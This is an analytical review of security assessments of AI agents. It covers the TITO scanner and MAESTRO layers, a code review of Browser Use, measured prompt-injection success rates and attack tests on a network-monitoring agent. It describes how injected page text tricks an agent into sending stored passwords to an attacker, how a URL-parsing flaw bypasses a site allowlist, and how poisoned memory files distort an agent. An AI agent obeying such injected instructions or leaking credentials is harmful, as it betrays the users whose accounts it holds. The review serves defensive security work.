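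TITO rated four more findings as medium, each for data crossing a trust boundary without validation. Together, they show that the assistant did not check data at any step from the user to the model, from the model to the tools, or from the tools to storage and outside services. A developer who looks at only one of these gaps could reasonably leave it for later, assuming that another step does the checking. For example, the person who wrote the database tool may expect the dispatcher to reject bad requests, while the person who wrote the dispatcher expects the model to refuse them.

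If the dispatcher refused every shell command that staff had not approved, an injected message could no longer trigger one on its own, even if the other gaps remained.

The scan can't show how often a model would follow an injected instruction. In the ElizaOS experiments, the rate depended heavily on where the attacker had planted the text.

### Two different layer 4s

Leath and Huang describe the chain as running from L1 through L3 to L4, but also write that TITO covers L1 to L3 and that the remaining layers will need information from outside the code, such as infrastructure files and monitoring data. They use L4 to mean "tool and environment interaction" in the chain, but deployment infrastructure elsewhere in the article.

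TITO's documentation suggests an explanation, because its list of layers differs from MAESTRO's.

| Layer | MAESTRO (2025) | TITO's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Foundation models | Foundation models |
| L2 | Data operations | Data and knowledge |
| L3 | Agent frameworks | Agent frameworks |
| L4 | Deployment and infrastructure | Tooling and integration |
| L5 | Evaluation and observability | Agent communication |
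| L6 | Security and compliance | Deployment and infrastructure |
| L7 | Agent ecosystem | Ecosystem and governance |

A copy of the *TITO* documentation from 2 February (Leathal1, 2026) already used this list, nine days before the article appeared, and the headline chain most likely follows it. In MAESTRO's own numbering, the tool calls belong to L3, and L4 is involved only because the shell command runs on some machine. How much damage the command can do there depends on how the team has configured the container, which can't be determined from the application code alone. The claim that an injection amounts to a shell on the host therefore goes a little beyond what the scan can establish.

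The documentation also lists all seven layers as covered, which contradicts the article. The documentation has no layer for monitoring, so missing logs would show up only under STRIDE's repudiation category, if at all. A team that combines TITO's output with a manual MAESTRO assessment should match the layers by name rather than number.

### Reporting only what a change adds

Leath and Huang call threat model drift "the real enemy". They say the first assessment of an agent is often thorough, but it becomes outdated as different people add a tool, rewrite the system prompt, and install a plugin or a new memory store without updating the document.

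Their remedy is to run TITO on every pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before it joins the main version. TITO posts its findings as a comment and can block the change. With threat diffing, it compares the threat model of the proposed version with that of the existing one and reports only the difference. A full scan would repeat known findings each time, and developers would soon stop reading them. If the shop's developers gave the refund agent a tool for emailing customers, the comment would list the new route from a complaint to an outgoing email, but not the known payment route.

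Scanning the diff in each pull request is probably the most useful idea in the article, but it misses some threats. Threats already in the code when scanning begins don't appear in a diff, so a team needs to run a full scan first and make somebody responsible for working through the results. Diff scans also miss changes made outside the repository, such as when a provider updates the model or the operator of a remote MCP server rewrites a tool's description.

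Leath and Huang also write that a developer who edits the system prompt will learn whether the edit increases the risk of prompt injection. A static scanner can detect the edit, but measuring its effect would normally require running the model against attacks, and they present no such results.

The blocking rule needs its own test before a team relies on it, because the documentation is inconsistent. In the sample output, a change that introduces a critical SQL injection gets the verdict "warn", although the same page reserves "warn" for non-critical threats and "fail" for critical ones. A team could test the rule by submitting a deliberately vulnerable change.

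### What 204 recommendations mean for a team

For one moderately complex agent, TITO generated 204 recommended mitigations. If an engineer needed half an hour to decide whether each one applied, reviewing all of them would take 102 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. TITO therefore ranks the mitigations by how many threats each one addresses. In Leath and Huang's example, encryption and secrets management addressed nearly half of the threats.

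When deciding what to fix first, it seems better to start from the worst attack paths and look for a control that breaks each one, because the number of threats is a poor guide. Encryption protects a database from someone who steals the disk, but the assistant has permission to read the data, so an attacker who steers the model gets it decrypted. Better storage for secrets wouldn't stop an attacker from reaching the shell through a chat message. A permission check in the dispatcher would help far more, even if it addressed only a few of the listed threats.

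Leath and Huang report that every agent with tool access has critical findings. If that is right, a firm with twenty such agents can't use a "critical" severity rating to choose which one to repair first.

### How far to trust the scan

Outsiders can't repeat the scan on the same code because the article doesn't name the assistant. The article describes six of the nine threats and gives no false alarm rate or count of missed threats. Leath and Huang also say they have scanned "dozens" of agent codebases and that the vast majority had effectively no validation between the user and the tools, but they don't list the codebases, explain how they chose them, or give counts. Both men have an interest in the result, since Leath wrote the scanner and offers a paid version and consulting, and Huang devised the framework.

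The documentation names one target, a payments platform called JoonaPay, where TITO found 655 assets, 5,205 data flows and 19 threats in about 45 seconds. Leath doesn't describe the platform as an AI agent or report that anyone confirmed the threats.

Even so, the central finding is plausible, since anyone who reads a dispatcher can see whether it checks permissions. How often TITO misjudges this on unfamiliar code is still unknown.

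### Error rates of other automated tools

Researchers have evaluated several comparable tools, although most tested their own and none tested TITO. Two important measures are precision, the share of reported problems that are real, and recall, the share of real problems that the tool reports.

Some tools work from diagrams and descriptions instead of code. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested such tools on two deliberately vulnerable applications with 70 known flaws. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which relies on GPT-5, produced threats covering 65 of the flaws. Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in a bank's AI customer support. But the 65 includes merged results from two ThreMoLIA configurations, and the researchers didn't count false positives, so a tool that listed every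 conceivable threat would score 100%.

The evidence for *ASTRIDE*, which generates threat models from diagrams of agents, is weaker. Its developers trained image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic records. They report training curves and sample outputs but no precision or recall. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) had models sort threats to 5G networks, not agents, into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling".

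*Agent Audit* is closer to TITO. It scans an agent's Python code and configuration files. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 22 samples with 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. Semgrep found 10 and raised no false alarms. The benchmark is small, and the same team built both it and the scanner. *Agent Audit* doesn't follow data from one function into another, so it would have trouble detecting a path from a chat message to a shell that runs through several functions.

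Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, tested long routes directly. They made 14 altered versions of ten real agents, each with one or two hidden paths through which a secret could leave. They left the tools' descriptions unchanged, so a design analysis based on them would have missed the paths. For each path, a scanner had to recover seven facts, including the secret, the exit point and every step between them in order. The score was (full matches + 0.5 × partial matches) / 7.

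Semgrep scored 0.27, the best language model working alone scored 0.90, and ACaM scored 0.98. ACaM uses static analysis to establish the data flows and a language model to fill in only what the code's structure can't settle. The 0.90 overstates the language model's performance, because a tool that missed only the sequence, which an analyst needs to trace a cross-layer chain, would still score 6/7, or 0.86. Across all runs, the language models failed to give the full sequence 40% of the time, against 7% for ACaM.

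Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents. They checked all 123 of the most severe paths by hand, confirmed that each existed in the code, and built working exploits for ten findings. ACaM also reported 1,692 paths for indirect prompt injection, about 39 per agent. The researchers relied mainly on another AI agent to filter out false alarms among these.

A path from an agent's input to a sensitive operation may be harmless if something guards it. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, describes three tools that run a shell command. In the first, the agent's input determines the command. In the second, a fixed value overwrites the input before the command runs, and in the third, the code checks the input against a list of permitted values. A scanner that searches only for shell commands would flag all three. Cui's scanner found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories.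 Of 22 behaviours that Cui examined by reproducing them, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one awaited disclosure, and 20 had guards. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

A scanner that recognises guards can produce far fewer reports. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) presents a scanner for automated workflows that use AI. Switching off its guard analysis raised the number of reports from 519 to 881.

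Language models can help separate real flaws from false alarms, but they also discard some of the real flaws. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 848 cases of possibly vulnerable code flagged in add-on packages for agents. A simple static filter kept 99.7% of the real flaws, but only 41.9% of what it kept was real. A language model given the lines around each suspicious call raised precision to 60.0% but lost almost a tenth of the real flaws. Given the whole function, the model reached 66.5% precision but lost more than a third. The researchers ended up reviewing every flagged case by hand.

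## A manual code review of Browser Use

Browser Use is an open-source agent that operates a web browser. If a user asks it to fetch last month's invoices from a supplier's website, for example, it logs in, reads pages, clicks and types until it has the files. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) built a MAESTRO threat model of such agents and read Browser Use's source code by hand. They confirmed two weaknesses, one of which was an error inside a security check. A scanner that looks for missing checks could easily overlook such an error.

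### The choice of agent and its seven layers

Mudryi and colleagues chose Browser Use because they needed an agent whose code they could read, and most browsing agents are closed products. It also had more than 60,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and led their comparison on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, with 89.1% against 87% for OpenAI's Operator. The agents' own developers reported these scores, so a two-point lead means little, but Browser Use's popularity was reason enough to review its code.

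The reviewers also expected closed products with similar designs to share Browser Use's weaknesses. This is plausible for prompt injection, because any browsing agent has to pass page content to a model. A shared error in a single function is much less likely, because another company would have to make the same mistake. The designs also differ. Operator, for example, has a second model that monitors for suspicious behaviour and can pause the task.

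For the threat model, the researchers assigned the parts of a browsing agent to MAESTRO's layers. The last column of the table shows the number of distinct threats they list for each layer in an appendix.

| Layer | Parts of a browsing agent | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation models | The language model and the model that interprets screenshots | 5 |
| L2 Data operations | Page text and code, screenshots, cookies, stored extracts from pages | 5 |
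| L3 Agent frameworks | The program that runs the agent, with its prompt templates and list of tools | 5 |
| L4 Deployment and infrastructure | The browser, its container, network proxies | 5 |
| L5 Evaluation and observability | Navigation records, logs, screenshots kept for replay | 3 |
| L6 Security and compliance | Stored credentials, lists of allowed and blocked sites, content filters | 3 |
| L7 Agent ecosystem | Other agents, the protocols that connect them, shared knowledge bases | 6 |

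The threats concern browsing agents in general, and some fit the reviewed program poorly. All six L7 threats involve several agents working together, but the code review examined only one agent. The L5 threats assume a monitoring system, but Mudryi and colleagues found none in the open-source version.

### From a hostile page to a stolen password

Browser Use runs the usual agent loop. At each step, it puts the text and clickable elements of the current web page into the prompt along with the user's task, and the model returns an action, such as opening an address or typing in a field.

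Some tasks need a login, so users can give the agent credentials. The software keeps the real password on the user's side and gives the model only a placeholder, such as "supplier_password". When the model outputs a command to type the placeholder into a form, the software types the real password instead. The company that runs the model therefore never receives the real password.

An attacker can exploit this feature by leaving text on a page that the agent will read. The text imitates a new task and tells the agent to visit the attacker's site and submit its placeholders there. If the model complies, the software swaps in the real values, just as it would on the supplier's login page, and the attacker receives the password. The placeholders hid the password from the model, but the software did not restrict the password to the site where it belonged. Mudryi and colleagues scored this weakness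 8.8 out of 10. It has no number in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

In MAESTRO's terms, the chain runs from the page text (L2) through the model (L1), the tool call (L3) and the browser (L4) to the stored credentials (L6). In the threat model's chain, the attacker also breaks out of the browser's container, falsifies logs (L5) and passes false information to other agents (L7). The researchers didn't demonstrate any of these additional steps.

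### A site check that misread web addresses

Browser Use also let users restrict the agent to an allowlist of websites. The list was empty by default, and in the code that Mudryi and colleagues reproduce, the check approves every address when the list is empty. They describe the policy as denying every site that the user has not listed, which was true only for users who had made a list.

The flaw found in the review of the check is now CVE-2025-47241. A web address can contain a user name and password in front of the host name, the part that identifies the computer to contact. The check treated everything before the first colon as the host, as if that colon always introduced a port number. But in an address with login details, the first colon comes after the user name. An attacker could use a permitted site's name as the user name and pass the check, while the browser connected to a different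 host, such as the attacker's own site or an internal service that outsiders can't normally reach.

The error is easy to miss because the check worked correctly on ordinary addresses. A scanner that recognises guards, like Cui's, might well count the route to the browser as protected. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to ask whether the check and the browser parse an unusual address the same way. The fix is small because the Python function the check already used to split the address can also return the host name by itself.

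Mudryi and colleagues found the flaw in version 0.1.44 and report that the maintainers fixed it in 0.1.45. However, the project's page in Python's package index, *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026), lists no version 0.1.44. It lists 0.1.43 on 2 May 2025 and 0.1.45 the next day. An advisory in the public vulnerability database OSV, *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026), lists every release up to 0.1.43 as affected. Operators should therefore treat any version older than 0.1.45 as vulnerable.

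The flaw's severity is less clear than the study's score of 9.3 suggests. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it 4.0, or medium. Both scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates severity from answers to fixed questions. OSV's record for the 9.3 describes an easy attack with a high loss of confidential data. The 4.0 is based on a difficult attack, no loss of confidential data and minor tampering, according to the answers reproduced on Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025).

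Much of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after the agent reaches a forbidden site. The visit alone may disclose nothing, but it could disclose a great deal if the agent holds passwords or runs inside a company network. A team should probably rescore the flaw for its own installation.

### Why the two weaknesses are worse together

Suppose a company gives the agent the password to its supplier's website and allows it to visit only that site. Someone then posts hostile instructions in a product review there. If the allowlist works, the browser will block the attacker's site even if the model follows the instructions. However, the model could still post the password in a public review on the supplier's site.

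If the allowlist has the flaw but nobody has planted any text, the agent can reach the forbidden sites. However, it has no reason to use a specially constructed address unless it finds one in a link. With both weaknesses, the attacker's text gives the agent the instruction and an address that passes the check, and the password leaves the company.

The flaw therefore most affected users who had set up an allowlist to contain prompt injection. According to Mudryi and colleagues, the allowlist was the project's only security mechanism, and injected text could get around it. The flaw changed nothing for users without an allowlist, because their agents could already visit any site.

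The researchers never showed the two weaknesses working together. Their demonstration code sets no allowlist, so the agent could reach the attacker's site without a disguised address. It follows fairly directly from the code that the weaknesses can be combined, but nobody has reported how reliably a model would copy out such an address when told to.

### Thirty-two threats and two confirmed weaknesses

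The appendix has 35 rows of threats. Three are duplicates, because the table of monitoring threats appears again under the title of the deployment layer. Of the 32 distinct threats, Mudryi and colleagues rate 6 as critical, 10 as high, 13 as medium and 3 as low. Two of the three threats rated low involve planted memories, although the ElizaOS researchers had used planted memories to redirect payments two months earlier.

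Prompt injection is one of the 32 threats. The appendix gives the example of an agent that sends stored login details to an attacker's site, and the researchers then demonstrated a similar attack. They don't report testing the other 31 threats, so the comparison with two confirmed weaknesses doesn't show how many of the 32 are real.

The threat list omits the allowlist flaw, which had the highest score in the study. This is surprising, because the researchers placed lists of allowed sites in L6 and mentioned bypassing such lists when they explained why they needed MAESTRO. Their three L6 threats are theft from the credential store, evasion of rate limits and evasion of content filters.

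Little about the two confirmed weaknesses seems to have depended on the layers. According to OSV, the allowlist flaw was found in a manual source code review. Mudryi and colleagues use a separate division of the agent into perception, reasoning, planning and tools, and place the flaw in "tools". They don't describe a layer leading them to either weakness. The cross-layer chain helps explain why misreading an address matters, but the steps of the attack explain that almost as well.

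The layers were more useful for risks that depend on how someone deploys the agent. One L4 threat is a browser debugging port that strangers can reach and use to take over the session. Zunic now warns of a local version. When Browser Use starts its own browser on the user's machine, it opens an unauthenticated debugging port, so other users of a shared machine can attach to the browser and its logins. The appendix had rated the threat low, but an operator who worked through the L4 list would at least have checked the port.

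An analyst who used L6 to ask where the software enforces the list of allowed sites, and which addresses could bypass it, would have reached the faulty function, but someone would still have had to read that function closely.

### What one demonstration can establish

For the credential attack, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and two invented credentials. They told the agent to visit a code repository they controlled, open its issues (public discussion posts) and read the descriptions. One issue contained the hostile text. The test shows that the full chain can work in released software, but not how often, because Mudryi and colleagues report neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. The task also favoured the attacker by sending the agent straight to the hostile text.

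Mudryi and colleagues argue that Browser Use made injection more likely by putting page content at the end of the prompt. Earlier research had found that language models make more use of material at the beginning and end of a long prompt than in the middle. The paper's sample prompt has the page content last, but its numbered list of the prompt's parts has the user's task last. If the list is correct, the earlier research would predict that the model gives extra weight to the user's instructions. Running the same attack with both orders would show whether the position matters.

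The paper also aims to measure how far existing defences reduce the success of prompt injection under realistic conditions, but it relies on results from other papers. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, a detector cut attack success from about 25% to 8%. In another project, a planner that never received raw untrusted content cut it to 0%. Nobody tested either defence on Browser Use. The second might be difficult to transfer, because a browsing agent often has to read a page before it can plan the next step. To choose the cheapest of three delivery options, for instance, it needs to see their prices.

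### How often prompt injection works in 2026

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at resisting fixed, hand-written attacks in a browser. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried such attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none of the 140 attempts on multi-step web tasks succeeded. With that many attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%.

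Other recent papers report attack success rates of 42% to 98%. Saban argues those figures come mostly from retired models and from the most vulnerable model in each paper. He also thinks they depend more on the researchers' machine-optimised text than on the general type of attack.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of optimising the text of prompt injections. It collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and used them to attack seven models on 1,024 tasks in a sandbox. If the original text failed, another model used the agent's response to rewrite it, for up to 64 attempts in total.

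| Model under attack | Original text | Adapted text, all goals | Adapted text, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Five other models | 0.59–4.00% | 78.81–95.41% | 59.45–91.41% |

The results for the original text agree well with Saban's. A team that tests its agent only with known attack strings would probably conclude that the agent is safe, but it would not be safe against an attacker who revises those strings. Browser Use is free, so the attacker can refine the text on a private copy instead of making 63 failed attempts on the victim's agent.

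The last column is the better guide to credential theft because its attacks require the agent to act, whereas many of the others only change its answer. The best and worst models differ so much on that measure that the choice of model becomes a security decision. Chen and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on the newest models in their study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

A model's ability to recognise an injection is poor evidence that it will resist one. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about a fifth of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

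A separate check before the agent acts could therefore prevent many attacks, but false alarms are a problem. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate detector among the general-purpose models, wrongly flagged 14% of clean pages when it read them as HTML. If the errors were independent, a task covering 20 pages would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The small detector that Chen and colleagues trained flagged 1.35% of clean pages, which would lower the chance to 24%. These clean pages were copies of attacked pages with the injection removed, so the rates on ordinary browsing may differ.

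### Browser Use's current safeguards

Browser Use has changed a lot since the review. In the code that OSV reproduces, the `disable_security` setting was on by default. Browser Use's *All Parameters*, a reference page for the later 0.x versions, lists it as off by default and warns that turning it on disables all of the browser's security features.

Users can now tie a password to a site so that the software types it only there. This addresses the 2025 attack more directly than an allowlist does, because the software would not enter the supplier's password on the attacker's page. The protection is optional, however. *Sensitive Data*, a Browser Use guide for the 0.x versions, recommends an allowlist, but its example code sets none and makes the credentials available on every website, so developers who copy it get neither protection.

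A larger change is in what the model can do. The reviewed version gave it a set of browser actions, such as clicking and typing. Browser Use's *Changelog* describes the move to a command-line tool that lets an agent run Python freely, and the Python library has worked the same way since version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026. The agent's developers consider this more capable, and it probably is. It also makes much of the L3 analysis from 2025 out of date. That analysis gave an agent gaining the ability to run system commands as an example of a threat, but the agent now normally works by running code the model writes.

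The allowlist still exists and is stronger in one respect, because in most modes the browser itself now blocks forbidden navigation, including redirects. But Zunic calls it "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox". A permitted page can still send requests to other hosts, and the model's Python code can open most kinds of network connection without going through the browser. The code can also read the passwords that the software hides from the model's text. A model hijacked by prompt injection might therefore take a password and send it out without visiting a forbidden page, and neither the allowlist nor the rule tying each password to a site would prevent this.

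Saban also found that models that resisted every multi-step attack in the browser were vulnerable on a benchmark for coding agents, where attacks hidden in add-on "skills" succeeded in up to 100% of cases. An agent that browses by writing Python shares features with both browser agents and coding agents, and no published measurement shows which it resembles under attack.

After each run, Browser Use also asks the same model to judge what happened and report any prompt injection. Models often recognise the injections they follow, so this may catch a good share of attacks. But because the check happens after the run, if an attack has stolen a password, the user can only change it.

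Google's agent for Chrome enforces the restriction outside the acting model. A separate component, which web content can't reach, decides which sites the agent may read and which it may also act on. The browser can withhold all other sites' content from the agent, and the agent can't add a site without that component's approval. Browser Use can't offer an equivalent guarantee while the model's code has its own network access. Zunic advises users to run untrusted tasks in a container or virtual machine, which moves the main barrier to L4. A container protects the rest of the computer but doesn't by itself stop code from sending a password elsewhere, so the operator also has to restrict the container's outgoing connections.

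## Attack tests on a network-monitoring agent

Unlike the Browser Use reviewers, who worked with other people's software, Zambare and colleagues built the agent they attacked, so they could compare its behaviour before and during an attack. Their agent monitors a computer network for faults and intrusions. In August 2025 they listed ten threats to it by MAESTRO layer, gave each a risk score, and tested two of them on a single node, with no other agents involved. Both attacks had an effect, but the effect of the first was much milder than one passage in the paper suggests, and the result of the second casts doubt on the risk scores.

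### How the agent works

The agent has seven modules. One captures packets, the small units of data sent across a network. A performance module tracks measures such as latency (how long packets take to arrive), and a security module checks for signs of attack, such as repeated password guesses. A language model uses the results, along with records of past events, to explain what may be wrong and plan a response. The other modules write logs and reports, carry messages between the agent and its users, and display a live dashboard where an administrator can accept or override the agent's decisions.

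If an office network slows down enough for latency to pass a threshold, the performance module detects it and the agent records traffic for about half a minute. The model then uses a summary of the recording to classify the slowdown as an attack or ordinary heavy traffic. A tuning module sets the recording length based on a file of past incidents called `history.json`. A longer recording gives the model more evidence but takes more time and memory to process. The tuning module is missing from the written list of seven modules, although the second attack depends on it.

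Zambare and colleagues assign the language model to L1, the pipelines that collect and filter network statistics to L2, and the logic that decides which module to call to L3. L4 covers the web server, messaging channels and containers. They place the logs and dashboard in L5, authentication and auditing in L6, and the connections to operators and other agents in L7.

The paper's abstract names LangChain as the toolkit for building the agent, but its implementation section names Pydantic-AI, which leaves one L3 component uncertain. Anyone checking the agent for supply chain threats would need to know which is right, because each library has its own dependencies.

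### Ten threats and their scores

The risk score is R = P × I × E, where P is the threat's likelihood, I is its impact, and E is its exploitability, which covers the access an attacker needs and the complexity of the attack. Each factor is rated 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), so a higher E means an easier attack. The last two columns of the table show each threat's main layer as listed in two of the paper's tables, one that maps threats to layers and one that lists the risk scores.

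| Threat | P | I | E | Score | Layer in the mapping | Layer in the risk table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | L4 | L4 |
| Chain-of-thought manipulation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | L1 | L1 |
| Planning and reasoning exploitation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | L3 | L3 |
| Multi-agent exploitation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | L7 | L3 |
| Instruction manipulation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | L7 | L3 |
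| Memory and context manipulation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | L1 | L3 |
| Critical system interaction | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | L4 | L4 |
| Supply chain compromise | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | L6 | L2 |
| Goal manipulation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | L3 | L3 |
| Knowledge base poisoning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | L2 | L2 |

Several of the threats concern the model's judgement. In chain-of-thought manipulation, for example, an attacker corrupts the model's step-by-step reasoning so that the model mistakes an attack for a routine backup. Critical system interaction is the misuse of a tool, as when a forged alert leads the agent to install a harmful firewall rule.

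Nine of the ten threats have the maximum impact rating, so the ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood and exploitability. Zambare and colleagues explain their criteria in general terms but don't give reasons for the individual ratings, so another analyst can't check why they rated goal manipulation hard to exploit and multi-agent exploitation easy.

Three invented threats illustrate the formula. A score of 3 is low, 8 deserves moderate consideration, and 9 is a high priority. By that standard, all ten threats to the agent are high priorities, so the labels would be little help to a team with time to fix only three.

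### What the multiplication hides

The ratings are ordinal, so they rank a high impact as worse than a medium one without measuring how much worse. Multiplying them treats a step from 1 to 2 as a doubling and a step from 2 to 3 as an increase of half, though the method doesn't establish these ratios.

Each threat's score is the product of three ratings from 1 to 3, so the 27 possible combinations give only ten scores: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 27. The ten threats have only four of these scores among them. Threats with quite different profiles can get the same score. For example, instruction manipulation and supply chain compromise both score 12, although instruction manipulation is more likely and does less damage.

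Some of the ranking depends on the numbers assigned to low, medium and high, even when the analysts' judgements stay the same. If low is 1, medium is *m* and high is *h*, goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning score *h*², while the four threats that scored 12 score *m*²*h*. With *m* = 2 and *h* = 3, these scores are 9 and 12. If medium stays at 2 and high is raised to 4, all six threats tie at 16. If high is raised to 5, goal manipulation and knowledge base poisoning score 25 and move ahead of the other four, which score 20.

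The top four threats, however, stay in the same order above the other six for any numbers with 1 < *m* < *h*, because resource exhaustion scores *h*³ and the next three score *h*²*m*. The score therefore separates an upper group from a lower one, provided the ratings are sound.

Engineers have long argued about this kind of score. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, criticises a method that multiplies ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. He compares two car faults that both score 360 and each affect about one vehicle in three. One makes the car dangerous without warning, but engineers have a fairly good chance of catching it in the design phase. The other spoils the car's finish, and they can't catch it at that stage.

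Wheeler still sees a use for the three ratings during product design, as long as nobody multiplies them. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, Jones makes the same objection to multiplying ordinal ratings in information security. He has an interest in the argument because he created FAIR, a competing quantitative method, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his motives.

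Likelihood and exploitability also overlap in the formula for the network agent. Attackers tend to prefer easy attacks, so ease should already raise an attack's likelihood, and multiplying by exploitability counts it twice. Yet the bottom two threats have high likelihood and low exploitability. That could make sense if many people want to attempt a difficult attack, or if the harm can also happen by accident, but Zambare and colleagues don't explain it.

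### Replaying a denial-of-service attack

The first test covered resource exhaustion, the threat with the highest score. Zambare and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from GoldenEye, a denial-of-service attack program, on a network interface. They set the rate to 10,000 packets a second and repeated the traffic five times.

The agent normally updated its dashboard every 7 to 8 seconds. During the replay, the longest interval grew to just over 13 seconds, about 1.6 to 1.9 times the normal interval. One passage in the paper says that the interval increased "about 13 times", which would mean waits of 91 to 104 seconds. This is probably a mistake for 13 seconds. Another passage gives the normal interval as 5 to 6 seconds, which would make the slowdown 2.2 to 2.6 times.

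An administrator watching the dashboard would hardly notice a delay of five or six seconds. The delay could matter more if the agent responded to attacks automatically, but the researchers did not measure that. They sampled processor and memory use every second but reported only that both reached their maximum.

The agent kept working for at least part of the test. The console output in the paper shows latency rising from about 24 milliseconds to more than 400, with no packets lost. The agent detected an anomaly, began a 32-second recording and started to analyse it. Zambare and colleagues don't report whether it identified the flood as an attack, which is probably the most important result for the owner of a monitoring agent.

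The same output also raises a question about the attack rate. The highest throughput it shows is about 55,000 bytes a second. A packet on an ordinary wired network takes up at least 60 bytes, so 10,000 packets a second should produce at least 600,000. The replay may have fallen well short of its setting, the agent may have measured different traffic, or the printed lines may come from before or after the flood. The paper's limitations section also calls the test an ICMP flood, but GoldenEye sends web requests, whereas ICMP is the protocol behind the `ping` command.

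An ordinary load test, in which engineers increase the traffic to a server until it responds too slowly, would have found the same slowdown without a threat model or any knowledge of language models. The replay test also had no comparison to show whether the agent's design made the slowdown worse. Repeating it with the language model switched off would be a simple way to find out.

There is some reason to expect a difference, because the agent does more work when it detects an anomaly. *NetMoniAI* (Zambare, Thanikella and colleagues, 2025), which describes a related agent, reports a test of normal traffic on a deliberately slowed connection, in which a 25-second recording contained 422 packets. At 10,000 packets a second, a recording of the same length would contain 250,000. A monitoring agent can't refuse the extra traffic as a web server might, because its job is to observe it, but it could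 analyse a sample.

### Twenty false entries in the history file

The second test was a memory poisoning attack. The tuning module chose a reasonable recording time, such as 34 seconds, when `history.json` held genuine entries or none. Zambare and colleagues then manually added 20 false records of severe attacks to the file. When they simulated an anomaly, the tuning module treated the network as highly threatened and recorded for longer. The larger recording slowed detection and used more memory and processor time.

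The recording was longer after the poisoning, as expected, but the size of the increase is unclear. The written results don't include the new recording time or any repeated runs. Recording times varied even without poisoning, from 25 seconds in the *NetMoniAI* test to 32 seconds in the console output and 34 seconds here, so a small increase would mean little.

This test is more interesting than the first because it demonstrates a chain across layers, in which false data in L2 led to a tuning decision in L3 and then to a shortage of computing resources in L4. Besides L2, both of the paper's tables list only L1 and L3 as layers that knowledge base poisoning can affect. The researchers recognised the link to L4 after the test and described it as poisoning that leads to resource exhaustion, but someone who relied on the tables to trace consequences would have missed it.

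It isn't clear whether the language model had any part in this chain. In *NetMoniAI*, the equivalent tuning component is in the part of the agent that collects data, not the part that runs the model. Zambare and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their agent's decisions follow fixed rules. If a rule set the recording time, the attack would work on any program that adjusts its settings from a file it doesn't check.

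The fix could be conventional. For example, if ordinary code limited every recording to 60 seconds, the attacker's false entries could not push the time above that limit. The paper recommends broader defences for each layer, including isolated memory in L2 and checks on the planner in L3. It does not report repeating either attack with a defence in place.

A more worrying attack would make the network look safe. An intruder could delete records of earlier attacks or mark them as harmless, so that the agent records too little and misses the next one. The paper's threat list includes an altered alert history that makes the agent miss a repeat attack. Most intruders would find this far more useful than slowing the agent down, and an upper limit on recording time would not prevent it. The researchers tested only false alarms, so they measured wasted effort but not missed attacks.

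### How hard is it to poison the file?

Before the test, Zambare and colleagues rated knowledge base poisoning as likely, damaging and hard to exploit, for a score of 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. Afterwards, they wrote that the test confirmed a "low-effort, high-impact attack" on unsecured memory files. If low effort means an exploitability of 3, the score rises to 27, which moves the threat from joint last to joint first with resource exhaustion. An exploitability of 2 would give 18.

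The original rating is defensible. Editing a text file is easy, but the test assumed that the attacker could already write to it. Someone outside the organisation would first have to break into the machine, and the definition of exploitability includes access requirements. An intruder with that much access might also be able to stop the agent or delete its logs, so the poisoned file may not be the worst problem. However, poisoning the file helps the attacker avoid notice, because the agent keeps running and nothing looks obviously broken.

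Both ratings can be right for different attackers. Poisoning the file is hard for a stranger on the internet and easy for an employee with an account on the machine. Readers can't tell from the score which attacker it refers to. A team using it would need to name each kind of attacker and the access they start with, then rate each one separately.

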